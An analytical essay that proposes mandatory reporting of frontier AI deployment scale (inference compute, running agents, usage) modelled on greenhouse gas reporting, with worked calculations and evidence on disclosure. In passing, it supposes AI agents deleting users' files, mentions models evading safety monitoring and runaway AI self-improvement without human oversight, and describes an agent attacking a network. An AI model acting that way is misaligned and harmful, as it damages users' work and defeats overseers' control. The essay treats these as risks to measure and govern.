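# Mandatory reporting of AI deployment scale, modelled on emissions reporting

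## What would be reported, and how emissions reporting works

Mandatory reporting of AI deployment scale would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report at regular intervals and by a common method how much they run those models. The reports would cover the computing power used to run the models, the number of AI agents at work, and how much people and businesses use them. The proposal is modelled on greenhouse gas reporting, which offers decades of experience with disputed boundaries, independent checks and false figures.

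The proposal combines plans for disclosing compute (computing resources), AI transparency laws, figures companies have published voluntarily, and research on environmental reporting. No single text sets it out in full. It would require only reporting, and would not cap use or require a licence.

A reporting duty would cover few companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives estimates for five frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The estimates draw on financial filings, analysts' figures and disclosures about power capacity, and each one combines research, training and the running of models. The duty would require each company to supply a figure from its own records and count the running of models separately.

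How often developers would report, and to whom, is still undecided. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report on internal deployment, meaning their use of their own models for their own work, every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They would publish a high-level summary and send the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. The same arrangement could serve the wider proposal. Emissions are usually reported yearly, and a figure that arrives a year late is still useful because warming depends on carbon dioxide that has built up over many decades. There is good reason to report AI deployment more often, because developers can move chips from one job to another quickly and a yearly average would hide the move.

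### Inference, tokens, chips and agents

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), training uses energy in relatively few, very large jobs, while deployment uses it in an enormous number of small ones.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two arithmetic operations, called FLOP, for every parameter in the model (the parameters are the numbers set by training). In an example from *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), a question and answer totalling 750 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a 2025 press figure for OpenAI, a year of inference comes to nearly 10^27 FLOP, about as much as the largest training runs the paper considers.

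Converting operations into a number of chips is harder. Bornstein and Bedi assume three seconds per query on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and 40,000 queries a second, which gives 120,000 chips. But their own inputs imply a higher total. They rate the H100 at 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second and assume it runs at half speed, so a query should take about 12 seconds. At 2.5 billion queries a day, or about 29,000 a second, that requires roughly 350,000 chips. Nvidia's rating for the circuits that do most language-model arithmetic is more than seven times higher than the one they use, and using it brings the total below 50,000. These estimates all describe the same usage, so companies' figures would not be comparable if a reporting rule left the conversion to each of them.

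Two units recur in the proposals. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, which allows different chips to be counted in the same unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

An agent is a running copy of a model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human input between steps. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), four chips served about ten agents at once, on a fairly small model of 27 billion parameters. The whole study took more than 8,000 agent runs and about 95,000 agent-hours. On one task, a team of 100 agents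 needed 40 chips for 12 hours to run the model, and another 100 chips to judge the work. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips, and vice versa, which is one reason to ask for both.

The agents to be counted are running copies, which a count of products would miss. The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agent products, any of which may have a great many copies running at once. Even people who want more disclosure disagree about how useful it is to count running copies. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many internal deployments were active at any one time, but ranked this below asking what tasks the models do and how much autonomy they have.

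The third quantity, usage, can mean tokens, prompts or users, and it includes the developer's own staff as well as paying customers.

### How emissions reporting works

To report its emissions, a company first sets a reporting boundary, which defines the entities and activities the report must include. It then measures or estimates those activities, converts them into a common unit and publishes or files the result. An independent party checks the figures, and where the law requires the report, a regulator can penalise a company that files late or falsely.

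Under the GHG Protocol, the most widely used standard for counting a company's emissions, a company first chooses whether to count operations by its share of the equity or by whether it controls them, according to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026). The two methods can give very different totals for a joint venture. A company that uses operational control counts all the emissions from a plant it runs and none from a plant it owns a stake in but does not run, as Deloitte's *Glossary of Selected Terms* explains.

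The Protocol then sorts emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 is what the company emits directly, for instance from its own boilers, vehicles and generators.
- Scope 2 is what power stations and other suppliers emit to produce the energy it buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products.

One company's Scope 2 emissions can therefore be another's Scope 3. Emissions from the electricity that a data centre buys count in its operator's Scope 2, and again in the Scope 3 of a law firm that pays for a chatbot running there.

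A company usually calculates its emissions by multiplying its activity data, such as litres of diesel or kilowatt-hours of electricity, by an emission factor. Bornstein and Bedi do this for the same 2.5 billion daily prompts. At 0.34 watt-hours each, the prompts use 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day. At 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average they use for the United States, that produces a little over 310 metric tonnes a day. Companies convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause equal warming, then add them to the same total.

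The choice of emission factor can affect an emissions estimate more than the measurement it is multiplied by. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (Llopis, 2026) compares ways for a customer to estimate the emissions of the AI services it buys. It finds that a generic factor for the whole information technology sector overstates them by 10 to 40 times, compared with estimates from physical data.

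Assurance is accountants' term for an independent party's conclusion on whether a report is accurate. "Limited" assurance involves less checking than "reasonable" assurance.

People often use "emissions reporting" for several different institutions, and the AI proposal borrows more from some than from others. One of them, the GHG Protocol, is an accounting standard for how a company counts its emissions, but it does not itself require any company to do so. The World Resources Institute, an American environmental group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a coalition of companies, launched it in 1998, according to the Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*.

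The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) legally requires large facilities to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. Emissions are reported for each plant, so outsiders can link them to particular places and owners. EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* uses the figures to assign responsibility for climate change. The programme's survival is in dispute. According to Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, the oil and gas industry wants weaker methane rules but also wants to keep the reporting system, because companies rely on it.

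The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, collects emissions data, caps total emissions from the sources it covers, and lets companies trade permits. Each reported tonne costs money, so accuracy matters much more to everyone involved than it does when reports only provide information. Trading systems now cover about a quarter of global emissions, but steep cuts have not followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade*.

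Finally, company disclosure laws put climate figures into documents that businesses already publish. Since April 2019, the United Kingdom has required large companies to include their energy use and greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. NEPIC, a British industry body, summarises these rules for AI users.

The AI proposal needs an accounting standard, which does not yet exist, and a legal duty to use it. It does not include a trading scheme. Companies would report to a regulator, as under the GHGRP, but each report would cover the whole company, as under a disclosure law.

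Reporting deployment scale would also not duplicate the work on AI's carbon footprint. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) reports that more than a dozen groups claim to be developing AI emissions standards and that none of these standards is widely adopted. Even a perfect one would measure emissions, not deployment scale. A developer that moved its models to a data centre on hydropower could run twice as many agents and report lower emissions.

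### Where the idea came from

Early proposals for AI reporting focused on training and relied on persuasion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) discussed standard ways to report compute but did not recommend a general requirement. It left open whether a common method was workable and who should see the results. It also noted that a growing share of computing happens in very large data centres, so reporting by a few operators could cover much of the field.

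CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, later argued for a compute accounting standard. It said that companies track money, energy and carbon emissions by shared rules, but each builds its own system for logging compute, and sometimes one division's figures do not match another's. CSET wanted bodies such as the US standards agency NIST to bring the industry together. It was mainly concerned with orderly bookkeeping, and treated risk as one of several uses for the records.

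*Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece by Epoch AI researchers in the *Communications of the ACM*, asked scientists to report the FLOP used in the final training run. It found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated their compute unambiguously. It rejected reporting only hardware and training time as a substitute, and admitted that the software tools for counting FLOP sometimes overcount or undercount. Casper (2025) set out seven principles for regulators on counting the cost and compute of model development so that companies cannot easily game the count, but these did not cover deployment either.

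A short post on an internet forum went much further. It proposed that every leading lab publish its audited compute spending roughly daily, for both training and inference and with a sensible breakdown, much as public companies publish cash-flow figures. It argued that compute spending is easier to define than "risk", and that rival labs would watch each other's numbers and raise the alarm at a sudden rise. It relied on severe penalties for executives to deter labs from disguising the spending. The proposal is only a sketch and has no counting method, but it combines mandatory reporting, auditing and coverage of inference.

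Interest in inference grew as training compute became a worse guide to what a model can do. Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act applies its strictest tier. It matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 by reasoning at length before it answered. Caparelli Piochi proposes declaring the maximum reasoning budget per call, but that is a model setting and does not show how many calls are made.

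Bornstein and Bedi's January 2026 paper appears to be the closest text to an emissions model for deployment. They propose a cap-and-trade system for inference alone. Their main arguments are energy use and the disadvantage that universities and small firms face, and they treat safety as a side benefit. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula A = O × B × C, where O is the company's own inference in FLOP, B is a benchmark for power per FLOP, and C is an adjustment the regulator can make. Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell.

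Their proof that the system reduces computation assumes that a company weighs the performance it gains from more operations against the cost of each one, a. In their model, the company performs x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where k describes how fast performance improves. Under trading, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b, so the cost per operation rises to a + b and x falls. But the proof holds the number of allowances the company receives fixed, while the allocation formula lets that number grow with the company's own use. A company that exactly meets the benchmark would in time receive enough new allowances to cover its growth. It would still gain by using less power per operation, but would have little reason to perform fewer operations.

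The important term here is O, because no regulator could run Bornstein and Bedi's scheme without a reliable figure for each company's inference. The scheme therefore presupposes the reporting duty. The scheme also covers only inference for consumers, so it excludes internal deployment, which worries safety researchers most.

Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, also borrows from emissions trading, proposing permits for high-stakes training runs. This is further from deployment than Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, but the argument about measurement also applies to deployment. Christoph writes that compute is "metered, logged and billed", and that a regulator can verify it "much as carbon emissions can be measured at the smokestack". If anything, the comparison understates how directly compute can be measured. Most companies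 calculate their emissions from activity data and factors, as in the example above, whereas a data centre's scheduling software records which chips ran and for how long. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise expects frontier developers to track their compute closely for cost reasons, and identifies sorting it by purpose as the main difficulty.

Others have proposed different forms of inference disclosure. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) surveyed eleven jurisdictions, found that their rules mostly cover facilities and training, and called for mandatory disclosure of each model's inference consumption. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The following month, Dean and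 Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), under which companies would publish audited figures for the share of their compute that goes to each use.

Financial disclosure is another possible template. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini proposes extending the reporting duties of listed companies to very large private AI firms, using existing forms. This would make audited accounts and material contracts public. Moini says it would not be a safety regime, and the forms do not require a count of agents or GPU-hours.

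### A tonne of CO2 and a unit of inference

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a cement works in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a lorry in Peru, whatever the cement or the lorry was used for. A regulator can therefore add up emissions from thousands of sources and treat the sum as a measure of damage.

Inference has no such constant. The 8 × 10^14 operations in Bornstein and Bedi's typical query could produce a recipe or one step of a break-in to a hospital's network. Knowing which model was used isn't enough to determine the risk either. Caparelli Piochi describes a cybersecurity agent whose underlying model, tested alone at a standard reasoning budget, scores below the threshold for dangerous capabilities. With web access and the ability to run code, the same model searches for weaknesses in a target and tries out attacks. A customer-service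 system may use a thousand times more compute without endangering anyone.

Christoph concedes the point ("Compute is not harm") and tries to repair the analogy with a risk multiplier that would work like an emission factor. Independent evaluations would raise or lower the number of permits that a training run needs. But Christoph's argument for compute was that it spares regulators subjective judgements about what a model can do, and the multiplier would bring those judgements back. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* proposes a more modest use of training compute, as a filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely. Inference compute can be used in the same way.

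A developer's figures would be what emissions reporting calls activity data. Engineers can convert them into H100-equivalents, just as an accountant can convert barrels of oil into litres, but nobody has a factor that converts tokens or agents into expected harm. A regulator who learned that a developer's inference had doubled in a quarter would still have to ask which models were running, for whom, and with what supervision.

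## What the figures would be for, and whether reporting changes behaviour

A doubling of inference is worth reporting only if somebody can draw a conclusion from it. Supporters of reporting say the figures would help people estimate how many things go wrong, see whether AI is taking over AI research, and interpret capability tests, and would let governments plan.

### Rates and totals

If a developer's AI agents take N actions and a fraction p of those actions go seriously wrong, the expected number of incidents is N × p. Safety tests estimate p, but almost nobody outside the company knows N, so a developer can truthfully announce a falling rate while the number of incidents rises.

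Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents take 100 million actions a day and that ten in every million go wrong, for instance by deleting files the user wanted to keep. That makes 1,000 incidents a day. A year later, better training has cut the rate by three quarters, to 2.5 per million, but the agents now take a billion actions a day, so incidents have risen to 2,500 a day. The developer would have had to cut the rate by 90% to keep the total flat while use grew tenfold.

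The argument assumes that the rate found in tests holds in real use, and that new actions are about as risky as old ones. The second assumption will often fail. The billion actions might divide like this:

| Kind of action | Actions a day | Incidents per million actions | Incidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service look-ups | 900 million | 1 | 900 |
| Changes to the developer's own code | 100 million | 16 | 1,600 |
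| All actions | 1 billion | 2.5 | 2,500 |

Doubling the look-ups would raise total activity by 90% and add an expected 900 incidents a day, while doubling the code changes would raise activity by only 10% but add an expected 1,600. A regulator who saw only total activity would therefore worry more about the increase in look-ups, even though the increase in code changes would lead to more incidents. Compute would also be an unreliable substitute for the count of actions, since one code change may use as much compute as thousands of look-ups.

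Multiplying N by p gives the right average even when failures cluster, but the average may be a bad guide for anyone preparing to respond to them. Copies of one model share its flaws, so their failures can cluster. A flaw that causes no incidents on 99 days out of 100 and 250,000 on the other day also averages 2,500 a day.

### Compute moving inside the company

AI that does AI research runs on the developer's own chips, as internal inference. If models take over staff's work, internal inference should grow faster than headcount, and perhaps faster than customers' use. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat a shift of compute and staff towards internal use as a possible sign of how fast a developer is automating its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts compute allocation alongside measures of how much of the research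 AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents.

A regulator would also have to rule out other reasons for the growth before concluding that research is being automated. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, consists largely of inference. A company that does more of this training will show more internal inference even if no agent does any research. Dean and Larsen put these training attempts in the same category as internal coding agents and safety evaluations, and then split the category by whether the work makes models more capable. A fall in customer demand would also raise the internal share, even if internal use stayed the same.

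Sorting compute by purpose helps, but it is hard to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much work as improving capabilities than too little. They note that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it partly because they think companies should be free to spend compute on safety.

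Shares can also mislead when the total is growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's compute budget grew at that fourfold annual rate and internal use stayed at 20% of it, spending on internal use would also quadruple in a year. A report of shares alone, which is the core of VCAD, would show no change.

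Analysts also disagree to some extent about what growth in research compute means. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. In this model, doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have bought more research compute to match, and therefore puts AI's own share below half. The exact split depends on how much research compute grew, which is the kind of figure a reporting duty would supply.

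### More inference per task

An agent's abilities depend partly on how long it may keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of frontier models with larger token budgets for each task. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, researchers estimated the task length, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model's success rate dropped to 80%. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

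Training compute is the same whichever token budget the user chooses, so a regulator who knew only training compute would miss the difference. The budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, and for models released over the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

More inference does not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. The argument therefore applies best to programming and hacking, and worst to fields where feedback is slow or absent.

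It also needs a more detailed figure than total inference. A trillion tokens a day could be a billion short chats of 1,000 tokens each, or 20,000 agent runs of 50 million. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A count of runs above, say, ten million tokens would give a regulator a rough idea of how many long tasks agents are attempting, which neither the total nor the average could provide.

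### Planning for labour, energy and security

Finally, governments could use the figures to plan for changes in employment, electricity demand and threats to national security. AI affects all three on a scale that officials can't observe directly. The case for this use assumes that planners could get the information they need from developers' figures, and that they couldn't get it more easily elsewhere.

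The figures' value for energy planning is doubtful. The daily prompts in Bornstein and Bedi's example put an average load of about 35 megawatts on the grid. A grid operator needs to know where that load falls and when it peaks, and electricity companies already meter the data centres. A developer's total would add useful information only if it separated inference from training, because inference follows customers' demand through the day, while training runs can be scheduled.

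Labour ministries have fewer alternatives. They can survey employers, but surveys are slow and managers may not know how much their staff use AI. A developer could report agent-hours by industry, which would show which industries were adopting agents fastest. But the developer couldn't tell whether an agent had replaced a worker or helped one.

The security case for reporting seems stronger. Only a frontier developer knows how many businesses and public bodies depend on its models and how many agents an intruder could redirect, and an official preparing for a failure or an intrusion there would want both numbers.

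### The case against scale as a measure of risk

The main objection is that scale is a poor measure of danger, and much of the evidence for this has come recently from AI developers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper includes Anthropic's own loss curve and argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

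*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped it before stopping the more capable o3. Kaplan attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

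Training compute is not a much better measure. Kaplan repeats a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models and that Anthropic now favours 10^25. He still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the totals include reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

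This evidence concerns training, and only the part about efficiency carries over to inference. If engineers halve the compute needed for each task over a year, a developer's agents can do twice as much work with the same inference compute. Any fixed threshold for inference compute would therefore go out of date in the same way as the one for training.

Other parts of Kaplan's evidence make inference look more important. Reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so some of the ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure appears only when the models use more tokens. Total compute can also be high when training compute is low. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency, and costs about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Ten such runs would account for about a seventh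 of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders can only estimate how much of the rest was inference.

Close observers disagree about how much the quantity of compute matters. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that a large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. In Tadepalli's model, the two are connected because researchers find efficiency gains by running experiments, which use compute. If that is right, the amount of compute used for research remains informative even when training runs stay small.

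For backslashN, the more worrying implication is that developers outside any monitoring scheme could soon train dangerous models on modest hardware. A reporting duty limited to frontier developers would miss them. The gap is smaller for large-scale deployment, since running a million agents still takes a great many chips, however little the model cost to train. But a small group may need only a few agents to do serious damage, and a reporting duty for large companies would not reveal them.

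The best reply to the objection is that scale and capability can be used together. Expected harm is N × p × s, summed over each kind of use, where N is the number of uses, p is the probability that a use leads to a failure, and s is the severity of a typical failure. Deployment reports would supply N. Incident records and monitoring help to estimate p, and capability tests help to estimate s, since a model that cannot write a working attack will do less harm when it misbehaves. A developer could have a very capable model that hardly anyone runs, or a mediocre one with a billion users, and either measure alone would rank one of them wrongly.

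Deployment figures could help testers measure what models can do. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If testers give a model 2.5 million tokens per task while customers routinely give it 50 million, the test understates what customers can do with it. Usage reports would let testers choose a realistic budget.

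According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after training, how easily models can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. None of the three measures how much a model is used, which makes sense because Kaplan wants to avoid runaway AI self-improvement without human oversight. A few thousand agents doing research may matter more to that danger than hundreds of millions of chatbot users. The number of actions matters much more for frequent, modest harms such as leaked data or bad code.

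### What emissions disclosure changed

The uses described so far depend on someone reading the figures and acting on them. A stronger claim for reporting is that companies behave differently once they have to publish. Greenhouse gas reporting is a good test of this because governments required it of some companies and not others. Economists compare the change in emissions among companies that had to report with the change among those that didn't over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes influences that affect both groups alike, such as a recession, but not those that affect only one.

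Since 2013, British law has required UK-incorporated listed companies to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018. The study used direct emissions from plants in the EU Emissions Trading System, where accredited verifiers checked the figures both before and after the new law. It left out power stations because Britain raised the carbon price for electricity producers in 2013.

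The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of production cost fell by about 13%, and profit margins did not change significantly. The plants' figures were already public, and anyone willing to trace each plant to its owner could have added them up. The cut therefore seems to have come from publishing a single total for each company where investors and journalists would see it.

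The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Downar and colleagues estimated it at 14 to 18% in an earlier draft. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found about 16% for the same law, using companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates. The treated group in the final version of Downar and colleagues' paper has only 24 companies, and the law introduced other environmental and social disclosures at the same time. The European data also don't show whether companies moved emissions to plants outside Europe.

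The American evidence comes from the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which took effect in 2010 and covered more than 6,200 facilities that produced about half of US emissions. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. US facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Tomar found that the cuts did not come simply from lower output or from moving production abroad, and that companies increased their capital spending.

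The programme's timetable also allowed a test of reporting without publication, because facilities began measuring in 2010 but the Environmental Protection Agency did not publish the data until January 2012. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions while companies were measuring and reporting only to the agency. This result is weaker than the main one, because Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before 2010. It is still some evidence against the view that confidential reports improve conduct without further action by the regulator.

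Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared US power plants that had to report under the same programme with plants that did not. Plants had to report if they emitted more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They found that emission rates (carbon dioxide per unit of electricity) fell by 7% at the reporting plants.

NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) also reports that some owners moved emissions to plants that did not have to report, and that emissions at some of these exempt plants rose by at least 25%. The tonnage is small. A 25% rise at a plant just under the threshold adds about 6,000 tonnes, whereas a 7% cut at a plant emitting a million tonnes removes 70,000. But the reporting plants were compared with the exempt ones, so moving emissions to exempt plants can make the reporting plants'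 improvement look bigger than it was. An AI developer could shift its work more easily, since it can use another company's chips without building anything.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found less encouraging results. Companies under the GHGRP reduced their carbon intensity (emissions for a given amount of business) more than unaffected companies did, but did not reduce their absolute emissions. The invented incident figures show the same pattern, with a drop in the rate but not in the total. This result seems to conflict with Tomar's, though Tomar studied individual facilities rather than whole companies. In a cross-country study, Tan, Luo and Su report cuts in all three scopes, which they take as a sign that companies did not just shift emissions to their supply chains. The effect depended on national institutions and culture.

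Taken together, the studies make it likely that public disclosure has a modest effect, around 7 or 8% in the more careful estimates. The evidence that private reporting has an effect is much weaker.

### Which pressures could work on AI developers

Downar and colleagues draw on earlier research to list the conditions under which a reporting duty changes the thing reported. The standard must be precise and somebody must enforce it. The figures must add information or make it easier to find, and they must matter to the company's value. Managers must also be free to improve the figure and have a reason to do so. AI reporting could meet all of these conditions except perhaps the last, because people haven't agreed whether a higher or lower figure is better. Most people think companies should emit less carbon if they can do so cheaply, but many would want an AI company to run its models more if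 they help more doctors and programmers.

Tomar's evidence most strongly supports comparison with peers as the channel. After publication, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31%. Facilities that turned out to be dirtier than their peers made larger cuts, and this pattern appeared only with data that managers could have seen at the time. A plant manager who learns that a rival makes the same cement with less fuel has a target and some reason to think it is achievable.

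AI developers would study each other's figures at least as closely, but publishing total inference could encourage the wrong behaviour. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer is seen to shift compute towards internal use, competitors may speed up their own automated research. Filing the details confidentially, as they suggest, would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also remove the comparison that seems to have changed behaviour in Tomar's study. Figures are better suited to publication when there is agreement on whether they should rise or fall, such as serious incidents per million actions or the share of compute spent on monitoring for misuse. Rivalry can also encourage openness, as when Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

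Evidence on investors is mixed even for carbon. Yang and colleagues found a stronger effect at plants with publicly traded owners, which a later version of the paper describes as consistent with shareholder pressure. Jouvenot and Krueger found that share prices rose for companies with low emissions relative to their industry and fell for those with high ones. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from capital markets under the GHGRP, but notes that figures in financial reports might influence companies through investors in a way that a government database does not.

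For AI, investors would probably push the total upwards, because more tokens and more agents suggest more customers. A developer that reported a fall would have to explain it to its shareholders. Investors might still respond to figures that point to legal liability, such as the number of agents working without review.

Public pressure has a similar difficulty. Downar and colleagues describe the British annual report as a kind of pillory, which works because customers and employees regard emissions as a fault. People who fear for their jobs or object to data centres might regard a large number of AI users as a fault too, but others would see it as a sign of a useful product. Narrower figures would be more useful to campaigners, for instance if they showed that a developer used 60% of its compute to build more powerful models and 4% to check for misuse.

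The remaining channel, fear of legislation, may transfer best to AI. Tomar found larger cuts at facilities whose senators favoured climate action, and at those connected to their representatives through campaign contributions. The GHGRP was mainly meant to collect data for possible future rules, including a price on emissions. No such price was introduced, but companies seem to have prepared for the possibility.

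Dean and Larsen summarise their plan as a comparable sequence, in which audited disclosure comes first and companies then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. Developers who expected such a cap would have a reason to shift their compute before it became law. But if they expected the government to base each company's limit on its past use, they would have a reason to use more in the meantime.

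## Measuring inference compute

A frontier developer could report its inference compute in operations, GPU-hours, H100-equivalents, tokens, energy or money. The choice matters because one measure can change while another stays the same or moves the opposite way. If engineers fit more requests onto each chip, GPU-hours and energy use fall while the number of tokens stays the same. If the company raises its prices, revenue may rise even though its chips do less work.

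| Unit | What the company already records | What the unit captures | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | Usually no direct count; engineers calculate one from tokens and model size | Arithmetic performed | Long inputs, cached input, discarded drafts |
| GPU-hours | Scheduling logs of which chips ran each job, and for how long | Chip time occupied | Type of chip, and how fully each job uses it |
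| H100-equivalents | Chip counts and GPU-hours by type | Capacity of a mixed fleet | The conversion ratio |
| Tokens | Billing and usage logs, often by model and customer | Text read and written | Model size, and the mix of input and output |
| Energy | Electricity meters | Physical load, including cooling | Efficiency of chips and buildings; training and inference may share a meter |
| Money | Invoices and accounts | What customers pay, or what compute costs | Discounts, subscriptions and profit margins; internal use has no invoice |

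For VCAD, Dean and Larsen want a company to keep such records in one database, with an entry for every job. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, and for inference jobs also the model and the number of tokens. A regulator with access to the database could calculate the number of operations from the tokens, compare it with the GPU-hours and ask about any large mismatch.

### From tokens to operations

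By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, one generated token costs

C ≈ 2N

operations, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for that token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters might have 100 billion active ones. The others still take up memory and therefore still affect how many chips the model needs.

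Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens a day. The work comes to

2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations a day.

If each chip completes 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a daily workload of 2 × 10^23 operations takes 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 278,000 GPU-hours. That would keep about 11,600 chips running all day. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10^15 operations a second for this kind of arithmetic, so H100s handling this workload would be running at about a fifth of their rated speed. If engineers doubled that utilisation, the developer would need only about 139,000 GPU-hours and 5,800 chips. A regulator who saw only the chip count would think deployment had halved, although customers received just as many tokens.

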